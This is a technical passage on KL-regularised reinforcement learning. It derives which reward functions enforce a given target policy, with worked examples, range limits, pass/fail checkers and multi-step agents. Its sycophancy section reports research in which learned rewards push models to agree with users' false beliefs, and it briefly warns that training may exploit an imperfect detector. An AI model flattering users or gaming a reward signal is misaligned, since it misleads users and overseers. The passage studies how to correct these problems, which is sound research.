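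### A sharpened copy of the reference

Suppose the developer wants the model to concentrate on the answers it already finds most likely. The power distribution raises each reference probability to a power α > 1 and rescales. Putting it into the inverse formula, and moving the rescaling constant into c, leaves

r(y) = β(α − 1) log π_ref(y)

The reward is a multiple of the answer's log-probability under the reference. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* shows that if the reward is log π_ref(y), the optimum is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, α is 11, and B in the example has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. To get α = 2 at the same β, the developer would use 0.1 log π_ref(y) as the reward, and the optimum would be about (0.990, 0.010, 0.0001).

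One pass through the reference is enough to score a text, but sampling from this target is hard because the correct probability of each token depends on the text that could follow it. Sharpening each token's probabilities separately therefore does not produce the target. For example, suppose a reference begins an answer with one of two words, each half the time. The first word has a single possible continuation, and the second has ten equally likely ones. With α = 2, sharpening token by token leaves the two words equally likely. In the power distribution, the first word has weight 0.5² = 0.25 and the second has 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, so the first is ten times as likely. The paper proves a general version, in which the discrepancy depends on how spread out each word's continuations are.

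This case is a good answer to the circularity objection, because the reward takes little compute to evaluate, while sampling from the policy without training takes a lot. The paper's solution is to draw samples from the power distribution once and train a model on them. On reasoning tasks, such a model can match or exceed direct sampling while using much less compute per answer.

Sharpening improves accuracy only if the reference tends to give right answers higher probability than wrong ones. The paper shows that the gain depends on the covariance between the true reward and the reference's log-probability. If C is the right answer in the running example, sharpening makes the model less accurate.

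### A mixture of old and new behaviour

The target that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan specify keeps a share w of the old behaviour and gives the remaining share to the new. If the old behaviour is the reference and p_new is the new one, the inverse formula gives

r(y) = β log [w + (1 − w) p_new(y)/π_ref(y)]

To compute the reward, the developer must be able to calculate an answer's probability under both the old and the new behaviour. In the example, if w is one half and the new behaviour is (0, 0.2, 0.8), the target is (0.45, 0.145, 0.405) and the rewards are about −0.069, 0.048 and 0.370.

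The new behaviour never gives A, yet A's reward is only slightly negative. No reward in this scheme falls below β log w, so each old answer keeps at least a fraction w of its reference probability. With w = 0 there is no such floor, A's reward is minus infinity, and the model stops giving any old answer that the new behaviour never gives.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that supervised training on new data alone has this second outcome. In a model with one component for each behaviour, it drives the old component's weight to zero, even if both components are already correct. If training instead minimises the policy's divergence from the mixture, the optimum has the intended shares. Their proofs use bell-shaped distributions that overlap everywhere, so the support condition holds automatically. With a language model, the developer has to check that the reference can produce the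 new behaviour at all.

### The closest policy without added sycophancy

Sometimes the developer can state a property of the target but none of its probabilities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider a learned reward that favours agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Among the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference does, they choose the one with the least KL divergence from the policy that is optimal for the learned reward.

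They prove that this policy is unique and that a simple change to the reward enforces it: subtract a penalty λ from every answer that agrees with the false belief. With β as the penalty strength (they use the symbol for its inverse), the amount is

λ = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over its other answers. Tilting multiplies the total weight of the agreeing answers by m₁ and that of the others by m₀. Subtracting λ makes the two factors equal, so both groups return to their reference shares. If the learned reward does not increase agreement in the first place, λ is zero.

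Suppose that A corrects the user's mistake while B and C agree with it, and that the learned rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. At β = 0.1 the optimum agrees 26% of the time, against 10% for the reference. The formula gives λ of about 0.116, and the corrected optimum is (0.900, 0.077, 0.023), which brings agreement back to 10%. C is still 0.30 times as likely as B, as in the uncorrected optimum, so the correction preserves the reward's effect on their relative probability.

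Here the developer needs only two averages and a way to recognise agreement, and never has to write down the target. Recognising agreement is the harder part. Shapira and colleagues warn that it is often implicit, and that training against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's errors. A separate λ for each prompt would also take a lot of resources and might not carry over to new prompts, so they suggest a single λ that limits agreement on average.

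They tested how often learned rewards favour agreement, but not the correction itself. For each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake, they used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

### Equal probability for several good answers

A developer may want variety among right answers, for example in creative writing or drug discovery. A checker that gives every right answer the same reward does not provide this variety. If B and C both earn 1, B stays nine times as likely as C.

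The inverse formula supplies the missing term. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, two answers have equal probability at the optimum exactly when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

So C's reward must be β log 9, or about 0.22, higher than B's. If the rewards are fixed, we can solve the same condition for β. In one of their simulations, the reward had two peaks, of 0.75 and 1, with log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. According to the condition, the two peaks should be equally likely at a β of about 0.132, and the trained policy did switch from the lower peak to the higher one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

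Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), applies the condition to all good answers at once. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch of samples, MARA picks the one that the reference finds most likely as the anchor, z. Every good answer y then earns

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

and the other answers keep their original rewards. In the example, B is the anchor and still earns 1, while C now earns 1.22. The optimum moves from (0.0004, 0.8996, 0.1000) to (0.0002, 0.4999, 0.4999). The developer has specified only that good answers should be equally likely, and the reference's log-probabilities do the rest.

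GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, they asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended up giving a single number. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model gave more often. But in theory, the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s. This cannot explain why a run would settle on 2, or lose a number that the original model gave reasonably often, so some of the collapse must have come from the training process.

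A test on creative questions compared MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, using a smaller Qwen model. With the KL penalty of J, MARA's answers averaged 1.45 on a second reward model not used in training, against 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO. The standard errors were about 0.10, so the advantage is modest. MARA produced 4.14 distinct answers per question, against 3.96 and 3.88, which is also within the noise, and its diversity of meaning was slightly lower than with either alternative. In drug design, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules on average than the established REINVENT method in all four comparisons, for example 6,834 against 6,569. Results on broader chemical diversity were mixed.

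The paper's title is too strong when the right answers have equal rewards. The optimum is then exactly as varied among those answers as the reference was, so it looks collapsed only if the reference already strongly favoured some of them. The title fits unequal rewards better, because at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by more than 10⁴³.

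MARA's target also has drawbacks that follow from its definition. An excellent answer becomes no more likely than one that barely passes the threshold. Each passing text gets an equal share of the probability, so an idea with a thousand acceptable phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one. Strange text that passes is also as likely as fluent text, whatever their probabilities under the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this change to the target as selectively weakening the KL penalty for good answers. If a checker tests only the final number in a solution, a garbled derivation that ends in the right number is as likely as a clear one, so the checker has to test for any quality that previously came from the reference.

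## How large the reward must be

By the inverse formula, if one answer's log-ratio exceeds another's by 3, its reward must be exactly 3β higher. Most rewards have a limited scale, often 0 to 1, so a target with the right support may still need larger reward differences than the scale allows.

### The range condition

Call the largest log-ratio minus the smallest, over the answers in the support, the target's spread. If the reward range is R, a target with the same support as the reference is enforceable if and only if

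spread ≤ R/β

On the support, every reward that enforces the target equals β times the log-ratio plus a constant. Its highest and lowest values there differ by β times the spread, so no such reward fits the scale if that difference exceeds R. Otherwise, the developer can choose the constant so that the lowest reward is at the bottom of the scale, and the highest won't exceed the top. The developer can give answers outside the support the lowest reward.

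In the running example, the log-ratios are −1.504, 1.204 and 3.912, so the spread is 5.416. At β = 0.1, enforcing the target requires a reward range of 0.542. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the largest β at which the target can be enforced is 1/5.416, or about 0.185.

A reward can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(R/β). The reference policy gives C once for every 90 times it gives A, while the target gives C five times for every two of A, so the reward would have to change the odds by a factor of 225. At β = 0.2 and R = 1, the largest possible factor is exp(5), about 148, which would make C about 1.65 times as likely as A instead of the target's 2.5 times.

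The same limit holds for the odds of any group of answers against all the rest, so a developer who knows only part of the target can use it as a quick test. Raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one half multiplies its odds by 10¹², so with rewards between 0 and 1, β can be at most 0.036. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. In the running example, C's odds against the other two answers together rise only 99-fold, which β = 0.2 allows, but the reward still cannot enforce the target at that β because the odds between C and A change too much.

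When training covers many prompts with one β and one reward scale, the prompt with the largest spread in log-ratio determines the largest workable β. With infinitely many answers, the spread can be infinite. Suppose the reference gives answer n probability 1/2ⁿ and the target gives it 2/3ⁿ. The divergence is finite, so some unbounded reward enforces the target. But the log-ratio falls without limit as n grows, so no bounded reward can enforce the target at any β.

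### A stronger penalty, clipping and standardising

Raising β shrinks the set of enforceable targets towards the reference policy. Doubling β shrinks the set as much as halving the reward range does. A target that is enforceable at one β is also enforceable at any smaller β, with the reward rescaled to match.

Clipping a reward to an interval leaves the optimum unchanged if every reward already lies inside the interval. The developer can ensure this by adding a suitable constant to the reward, provided the interval is at least β times the spread. In the example, clipping the log-ratio reward (−0.150, 0.120, 0.391) to the interval from 0 to 1 gives (0, 0.120, 0.391), which moves the optimum from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to about (0.53, 0.18, 0.29). Adding 0.150 before clipping avoids this. If the interval is narrower than β times the spread, clipping changes the optimum whatever constant is added.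 For example, clipping the shifted rewards at 0.4 lowers C's probability from 0.5 to about 0.20.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on verifiable rewards, standardises rewards by drawing a group of answers to each prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation σ. Subtracting the mean only changes the constant. Dividing by σ has the same effect on the optimum as replacing β with βσ for that prompt. Multiplying all the rewards by ten therefore changes nothing, because σ also grows tenfold. A standard deviation is never more than half the range, so the standardised range is at least 2, however small the original rewards were.

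With exact standardisation, each target has a single workable β instead of every β up to a limit. σ depends on the policy that drew the answers, so it changes during training, and the target has to remain optimal once the policy reaches it. At that point the standardised rewards have a standard deviation of 1 under the target. An enforcing reward is β times the log-ratio plus a constant, so the standard deviation of the log-ratio under the target must be exactly 1/β. In the example it is 2.12, which requires β = 0.47. At β = 0.1, no reward would keep the policy at the target, because standardising would enlarge the reward differences and push the policy past it. Some implementations add a small constant to the variance before dividing, which relaxes the restriction only for rewards that vary little compared with that constant.

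### Pass/fail rewards

A checker that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail has a reward range of 1, but it can use only the two ends. Let p be the reference's pass rate. Tilting multiplies the weight of every passing answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the failing answers' weights alone, so

odds of passing at the optimum = exp(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Answers with the same mark keep their reference proportions.

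If B and C pass in the example, p is 0.10 and the odds of passing are one to nine. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the odds to about 2,447 to one and the pass rate to about 0.9996, and B is still nine times as likely as C.

By the inverse formula, a checker can enforce a target if and only if the ratio π_T/π_ref takes at most two values on the support and, if there are two, their logarithms differ by 1/β. The condition is necessary because two marks can produce only two log-ratios, separated by 1/β. Conversely, if a target has two such ratios, a checker that passes exactly the answers with the higher ratio enforces it. If there is only one ratio, the target is the reference, and the developer gets it by giving every answer the same mark.

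The example's target has three different ratios: 0.22, 3.33 and 50. A pass/fail reward can produce only two, but adding a third mark is enough. The three log-ratios happen to be evenly spaced, so marks of 0 for A, one half for B and 1 for C produce the target at β = 0.185. In general, a checker needs at least as many different marks as the target has different ratios.

A target such as (0.10, 0.81, 0.09) does meet the pass/fail condition. Its ratios are 0.11 for A and 9 for both B and C, and the logarithms differ by log 81, or 4.39, so the workable β is 0.228. This is the policy that passes 90% of the time and otherwise resembles the reference. For a desired pass rate μ above p, the required β is

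β = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends thinking in terms of μ, because the same β has very different effects on strong and weak models. He suggests estimating p from a batch of the reference's answers and setting β from the formula. The comparison also applies to easy and hard prompts for a single model:

| Reference pass rate | Optimal pass rate at β = 0.228 | β for a 90% pass rate |
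|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 0.147 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.228 |
| 50% | 98.8% | 0.455 |
| 90% | 99.9% | infinite |

If β is the same for all prompts, a pass/fail reward shifts the log-odds of passing by the same amount on every prompt that has both passing and failing answers. A developer who wants a 90% pass rate on every prompt therefore needs a different β, or a different reward for passing, at each level of difficulty.

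The KL penalty for a high pass rate is bounded. Dymetman shows that as the optimal policy's pass rate approaches 1, its divergence from the reference approaches log(1/p), where p is the reference's pass rate. For p = 0.10, this limit is 2.30 nats, and the divergence at a 90% pass rate is 1.76 nats.

The fixed proportions among passing answers depend on the reward having only two values. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study a method in which a copy of the model is shown a correct answer, the demonstration, and scores new answers by how much more likely the demonstration makes them. At the optimum, this score replaces the reward in the tilt. Two correct answers can have different scores, and the one that is already more common will often resemble the demonstration more closely, so its share grows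 relative to the other's. In a simulation with 100 actions and two equally good regions, GRPO kept both regions at every positive β they tried, while self-distillation kept only one.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that GRPO's standardisation widens the reward gap between pass and fail from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is now the pass rate of the policy that drew the latest answers. The gap is 2 when half the answers pass, 3.3 when a tenth do and 10 when one in a hundred does. He treats training as a series of rounds, each solved exactly with the gap held fixed, and proves that any pass rate at which this process settles is higher than the reference policy's.

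For β = 0.1, Mroueh's formula implies that one exact round would raise the pass rate on a question from 1% under the reference model to above 99.9999%. When Mroueh trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics at this β, its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The model had not trained on those questions, so this result does not test the formula directly, but it does show that a model can finish training far from the optimum for its β.

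### Long responses

Since the log-ratios of a response's tokens add up, a target that changes every token slightly can have a very large spread.

Suppose a response has 500 tokens, and at each position the reference chooses between two tokens with equal probability. The target gives the first token probability 0.55 and the second 0.45, independently at each position. The log-ratios for one position are log 1.1 and log 0.9, which differ by about 0.20. Over the whole response, the log-ratio ranges from −52.7, if every token is the second option, to 47.7, if every token is the first, a spread of about 100. At β = 0.1, the developer needs a reward range of about 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, β can be at most about 0.01.

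The target's divergence from the reference is 2.5 nats, not much more than the three-answer target's 2.0, even though its spread is about 18 times as large. Divergence is an average, while the spread depends on the two most extreme responses, which almost never occur. The reference typically produces about 250 tokens of the first kind and the target about 275, both with a standard deviation of about 11. A reward that is correct for counts from 217 to 308 and constant beyond each end needs a range of only about 1.8 at β = 0.1. Its optimum differs from the target by about one part in a thousand of the total probability. For long responses, the range condition can therefore rule out reaching a target exactly while still allowing a very good approximation.

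This also means that a developer cannot confirm the condition by sampling. If two sampled responses have log-ratios that are too far apart, the target is unenforceable, but the widest gap will usually be between responses that were not sampled.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the token-by-token form of the optimum, which shows how a single reward at the end acts on each token. For any partial response, define

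Q = β log E[exp(r/β)]

where the average is over the reference's ways of completing it. The log-ratio of the next token is the change in Q that the token causes, divided by β. Q always lies between the lowest and highest possible rewards, so the changes along any response add up to no more than R in either direction, however long it is.

A reward range of 1 at β = 0.1 therefore allows a total spread of 10. If all of it goes to one decision, such as whether to refuse, the odds can change by a factor of 22,026. If it is split equally among 500 independent choices, the odds of each can change by only 2%, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 50.5%.

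Rewards at every token would relax the limit. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective that adds up rewards and log-ratios over all steps. If each of the 500 tokens can earn between 0 and 1, the total reward range is 500. At β = 0.1, the target above needs a range of 0.02 per token.

### Penalties in published training runs

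According to *F-GRPO* (2026), checkers typically give a right answer 1 and a wrong one either 0 or −1, so the reward range is 1 or 2 before any standardisation. The table converts published values of β into the largest change in odds for a range of 1. For a range of 2, every figure in the last two columns would be the square of the one shown.

*ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses the largest penalty. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tests a penalty of 0.04 on mathematical reasoning. *In-Context VLA* (2026) uses 0.01 for a robot-control model, and *R³L* (2026) uses the same value for its GRPO baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) and *Paved with True Intents* (2026) use 0.001, the last for a safety classifier.

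| β | Training runs | Largest change in odds | The same, spread over 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ReviewGuard, Mroueh | 2.2 × 10⁴ | 1.02 per token |
| 0.04 | PrAg-PO's test | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.05 per token |
| 0.01 | In-Context VLA, R³L's baseline | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 1.22 per token |
| 0.001 | DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Paved with True Intents | 2.0 × 10⁴³⁴ | 7.4 per token |

The range condition does not apply to runs without a KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026) sets β to zero for a model that reasons with tools, and R³L's own method also omits the penalty. DeepSeek found for V3.2 that the best penalty strength varied by domain and that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics.

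The three-answer target fits within every row of the table, so at these values of β the size of the reward rarely limits a target that concerns a single decision. The small number of different marks is a more serious restriction.

The largest figures are less extreme than they look, because reasoning models write long responses. DeepSeek-R1's training allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. A spread of 1,000 divided equally among that many tokens changes each token's odds by about 3%. DeepSeek standardised the rewards in groups of 16, which puts the gap between the highest and lowest rewards at about 2 to 6, whatever the original scale. The equivalent change is then roughly 6% to 20% per token. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, and each replacement permits a further change of the same size.

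Tests of different β values suggest that β matters for reasons other than the range condition. In-Context VLA's accuracy was fairly flat for β between 0.005 and 0.02 and dropped at smaller and larger values. PrAg-PO found that raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of GRPO training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method. It attributes the low accuracy to the penalty restricting exploration and keeping the policy too close to the base model.

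The optimum over all policies cannot explain that loss of accuracy. At β = 0.04 and a reward range of 1, the optimal policy succeeds in about 99.999% of attempts at a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts. If the penalty did lower accuracy, it must have done so by affecting the course of training or because of limits on what the network could represent.

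## Targets that act over many steps

The formula for the reward has so far treated each answer as a single choice. A robot, or a language model that runs programs and reads their output, makes a series of choices, and each one affects which choices come later. A target for such a system specifies the probability of every action in every situation. Rewarding a late action also raises the probability of the earlier actions that lead to it, so the formula needs another term to offset this.

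### States, actions and value

At each step the system is in a state s and takes an action a with probability π(a|s). The environment then moves it to a next state s′, at random, with probabilities that depend on s and a. Each step earns a reward r(s, a) and incurs a penalty of β times the log-ratio of the action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less:

J(π) = E_π Σ γᵗ ( r(s_t, a_t) − β log [π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] )

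The regularised value V(s) is the highest score available from state s onwards, penalties included. The value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where the average is over the next state. Once Q is known, the choice in each state is the single-prompt problem again, with Q in place of the reward. The optimum is therefore a tilted policy in every state:

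π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β), where V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

The sum is over actions, and V(s) is β times the logarithm of the state's normaliser.

### The reward for a many-step target

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that makes a given policy optimal. They used an entropy bonus, which pays the policy for being random, instead of a KL penalty. For any target policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state, their Theorem 1 states that exactly one reward makes the target optimal with v as its value:

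f(s, a) = β log π_T(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

A KL penalty with reward r gives the same objective as an entropy bonus with reward r + β log π_ref. Subtracting β log π_ref from f therefore carries the theorem over:

r(s, a) = β log [π_T(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The theorem needs finitely many states and actions and a γ below 1. With a KL penalty, the target and the reference must also have the same support in every state.

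To prove it, put this reward into the equation for V. The reference cancels, which leaves

V(s) = v(s) + β log Σ π_T(a|s) exp(γ E[V(s′) − v(s′)]/β)

Write g for (V − v)/β, the gap between the true value and the chosen one. Then

exp(g(s)) = Σ π_T(a|s) exp(γ E[g(s′)])

The right side is an average over the target's actions. Let m be the smallest value of g over all states. Every term in the average is at least exp(γm), so m ≥ γm. Since γ < 1, m cannot be negative. The same argument shows that the largest value of g cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere and V equals v. Q − V is then β times the target's log-ratio, so the tilted policy is the target.

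Every reward that makes the target optimal from every state has the form above. Rearranging the formula for the tilted policy puts the reward in that form, with v equal to the reward's own V.

The target is also the only optimum. With v as the value, the score of any other policy falls short of the target's by

β E_π Σ γᵗ KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_T(·|s_t))

which is zero only if the policy matches the target in every state it visits. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves a similar split into divergences at single states for training on comparisons between whole conversations.

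The theorem leaves one free number per state in the reward. With ten states and four actions, a reward consists of 40 numbers. The target fixes three probabilities in each state, since the fourth follows from the others, which makes 30 numbers in total. The remaining ten free numbers are the values v(s). A problem with one prompt and one choice has a single free number, the constant c(x) from the earlier formula.

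Ng and co-authors showed in 1999 that a developer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward, for any function Φ of the state, without changing which policies are optimal. This is called potential shaping, and Φ is called the potential. The v terms in the theorem are a shaping term with Φ = −v. Cao and colleagues point out that Ng's result holds for every environment, but that without regularisation, rewards that differ in other ways can also lead to the same policy in a given environment. With the KL penalty, two rewards in a fixed environment have the same optimal policy from every state exactly when they differ by a shaping term, averaged over the next state.

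### Text, one token at a time

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply this framework to language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Training on text usually has no discounting, so γ is 1 and the proof above does not apply directly. But responses end and no state ever recurs, so V can be computed backwards from the last token, with V = 0 for finished text. The reward for each token is then

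r(s, a) = β log [π_T(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + v(s) − v(s′)

Summing the per-token rewards over a response cancels every v term except v(prompt), because the v(s′) of one token is the v(s) of the next. The total reward is therefore β times the log-ratio of the whole response plus a constant for the prompt, which is the single-choice formula.

A small example has responses of two tokens, each either a or b. The reference gives each token probability 1/2. The target starts with a 80% of the time. After a it gives a again with probability 0.9, and after b it gives either token with probability 0.5. With β = 0.1 and v = 0, the rewards are:

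| Response | Reference | Target | First-token reward | Second-token reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.106 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.047 | −0.161 | −0.114 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.092 | 0 | −0.092 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.092 | 0 | −0.092 |

The developer can instead give the whole reward at the end. This means setting v to β times the log-ratio of the text so far, which is 0.047 after a and −0.092 after b. The first token then gets zero reward and the second gets the number in the last column. The first-token probabilities are still correct. The average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's completions is (2.88 + 0.32)/2 = 1.6 after a and 0.4 after b. Multiplying these by the reference probability of 1/2 gives the required 0.8 and 0.2.

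A single reward at the end of a response can enforce any target that token-by-token rewards can, as long as nothing limits its size. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove the counterpart for reward classes, which is that every token-level reward is equivalent, up to shaping, to β times the token log-ratio of some policy. They also observe that adding the same number, here the free v(s), to all of a model's token scores in one state leaves its probabilities unchanged.

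### When token rewards go wrong

A developer who designs each token's reward separately can easily get the v terms wrong. For example, when the first token is a, the developer might give a reward of 0.220 for a second a and nothing for b. That gap is β log 9, which correctly gives odds of nine to one for the second token, but it also raises the value of starting with a by β log 5, or 0.161. If the first-token rewards stay at 0.047 and −0.092, the optimal policy chooses a first 95% of the time instead of 80%. Subtracting 0.161 from the reward for choosing a first corrects this and brings the totals back to those in the table.

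Conversations have the same problem on a larger scale. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* argues against treating each turn as a separate problem, because the system then optimises the immediate reward instead of planning ahead. By the theorem, the rewards must be correct within each turn, and their effects on earlier turns must also cancel.

Using an ordinary average to score a partial response introduces another error. In the example with a single reward at the end, the reference's completions earn an average of −0.004 after a and −0.092 after b. Tilting the first token by these averages gives a with probability 0.71. The true V after a is higher than the average because the policy can still make aa more likely, which averaging exp(reward/β) takes into account. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, develops a method that tilts each token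 by its effect on the ordinary average, and notes that its target generally differs from the optimum for whole responses. Replacing the averages with regularised values removes the difference.

Whether an error in an estimated value matters depends on how the developer uses the estimate. If the developer uses it as a shaping potential, no error changes the optimum as long as all finished responses to a prompt have the same potential, because the potentials along the response cancel. If the developer tilts each token's probability directly by the estimate, errors can accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example with three equally likely tokens, one of them forbidden, and an estimate that is too high by a small fraction ε whenever the latest token is one particular permitted token. Over H tokens, the distance between the resulting distribution and the correct one grows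 at least in proportion to ε√H, until it reaches a constant size.

Even if the reward comes only at the end of a response, the trained policy's log-ratios can be non-zero at earlier tokens. Each log-ratio reflects both the token's own reward and the change in V that the token causes, so a token that ruins a response has a negative log-ratio even if its own reward is zero. *From r to Q* illustrates this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that learned to summarise Reddit posts from comparisons of whole summaries. In a summary of a post about a job offer, the researchers changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios fell at the altered words but changed little elsewhere. The researchers show only a few such cases and call the evidence qualitative.

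### Tools with random outputs

When a model calls a search engine or runs a program, the output becomes part of the state, and the model does not control it. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives the optimum for this case. The calculation still works backwards from the last step, but it averages over the policy's choices and the tool outputs in different ways. V is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q/β), with the policy's choices drawn from the reference. Q is the ordinary average of the next step's V over the possible tool outputs.

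The difference matters for an agent that can either answer at once, for a reward of 0.5, or call a tool that succeeds half the time and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reference chooses each option half the time. Both options have a Q of 0.5, so the optimum is the reference. At β = 0.1, applying the single-choice formula to the whole record, as if the model had written the tool's output, gives a distribution in which the agent calls the tool 98.7% of the time and the tool fails about once in 22,000 calls. No policy can produce that distribution, because the tool still fails half the time. An agent that called the tool 98.7% of the time would score 0.438 after the KL penalty, against 0.5 for the reference. Zhang also warns that tilting the distribution over whole trajectories (full records of actions and outputs) can change the odds of tool outputs that the policy cannot control.

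A final reward can nevertheless enforce any target whose support matches the reference's in every state. Set v(s) to β times the sum of the log-ratios of the agent's actions so far. The tool's output does not affect this sum, so the ordinary average of v(s′) is v(s) plus β times the log-ratio of the latest action, and the reward for every step but the last is zero. The last step pays

R(trajectory) = β Σ log [π_T(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + c(prompt)

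The sum includes only the agent's own actions. The developer doesn't need to know how likely each tool output was.

Other final rewards also enforce the target, because the developer can add any amount whose average the agent cannot influence. For example, if a tool flips a fair coin, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails leaves the optimum unchanged. The test for a candidate reward is therefore less strict than for plain text. The developer again subtracts β times the summed log-ratio from the reward. The difference may now vary with the tool outputs, but its average from every state must be the same whatever the agent does next.

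In the example of the unreliable tool, the reference is optimal and all its log-ratios are zero, yet the rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0. A method that assumes the reward equals the summed log-ratio plus a constant would change the policy to fit these differences. *Building Math Agents* considers the DPO loss with the probabilities of whole trajectories. The tool's probabilities cancel from the loss, but the method does not always lead to the optimal policy. A calculator doesn't cause this problem because its input determines its output, so the v terms cancel along each trajectory as they do in plain text.

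### What the final reward has to depend on

The formula for the final reward uses the log-ratio of every action, and each log-ratio depends on everything before that action. Many training runs compute the reward from much less information. In *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025), a tool-using agent earns 1 if its final action matches the right answer and 0 otherwise. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) gives the final answer a weight of 0.9 and the correct formatting of the steps a weight of 0.1.

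In the two-token example, a reward that depends only on the last token cannot enforce the target, because the difference between its rewards for a and b is the same whatever the first token is. The target requires a second a to receive 0.220 more reward than a second b when the first token is a, but the same reward when the first token is b.

Tool outputs matter in the same way. Suppose a coding agent runs a set of tests and then reports either "fixed" or "not fixed". The reference policy chooses each report with equal probability, and the target policy reports the true result 99% of the time. At β = 0.1, the reward for "fixed" must be 0.46 higher than for "not fixed" if the tests passed, and 0.46 lower if they failed. A reward can enforce this target if it compares the report with the test results, but not if it depends only on the report, because the gap would then be the same in both cases.

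A reward for the final answer can change earlier actions, but only through their effect on the answer. If searching for sources makes a right answer more likely, the optimal policy searches more often than the reference policy. If searching doesn't change that likelihood, the two policies search equally often. A developer who wants more searching for another reason, such as letting readers check the sources, has to reward it directly.

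### Rewards that depend only on the state

In robotics and games, the reward often depends on where the system is and not on what it does there. Such a reward can enforce a target only if, for some v, the action drops out of the formula. Since v(s) does not involve the action, the condition is that

β log [π_T(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] − γ E[v(s′)]

depends on s alone. Equivalently, for any two actions a and b in the same state,

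β (log-ratio of a − log-ratio of b) = γ (E[v(s′)] after a − E[v(s′)] after b)

If two actions have the same consequences, the right side is zero and the two log-ratios are equal, so no state-only reward can change the relative odds of these actions. For example, if a robot can open a door equally well with either hand, a reward for being in the next room leaves its preference between hands the same as in the reference policy.

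Different consequences are necessary but not sufficient for a reward to enforce a target. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms and at each step either stays or switches. The reference does each half the time, β is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. A target that puts the robot in room 2 after 90% of steps, whichever room the step starts in, passes the test. In room 1, switching must be nine times as likely as staying, and in room 2 it must be one-ninth as likely. Both requirements hold if v is 0.244 higher in room 2 than in room 1. A reward of 0.244 for each step that begins in room 2, and zero for each step that begins in room 1, therefore enforces the target.

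Now suppose the target switches rooms 90% of the time from either one. Room 2 would have to be more valuable than room 1 for the robot to leave room 1 that often, and less valuable for it to leave room 2. No state-only reward can meet both conditions, but a reward that depends on the action can enforce this target if it is 0.220 higher for switching than for staying.

The example is typical because the condition gives more equations than unknowns. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) equations, one for each independent probability in the target. The unknowns are the n values of v, but adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the differences, so at most n − 1 are free. A state-only reward therefore cannot enforce every target, even with two actions.

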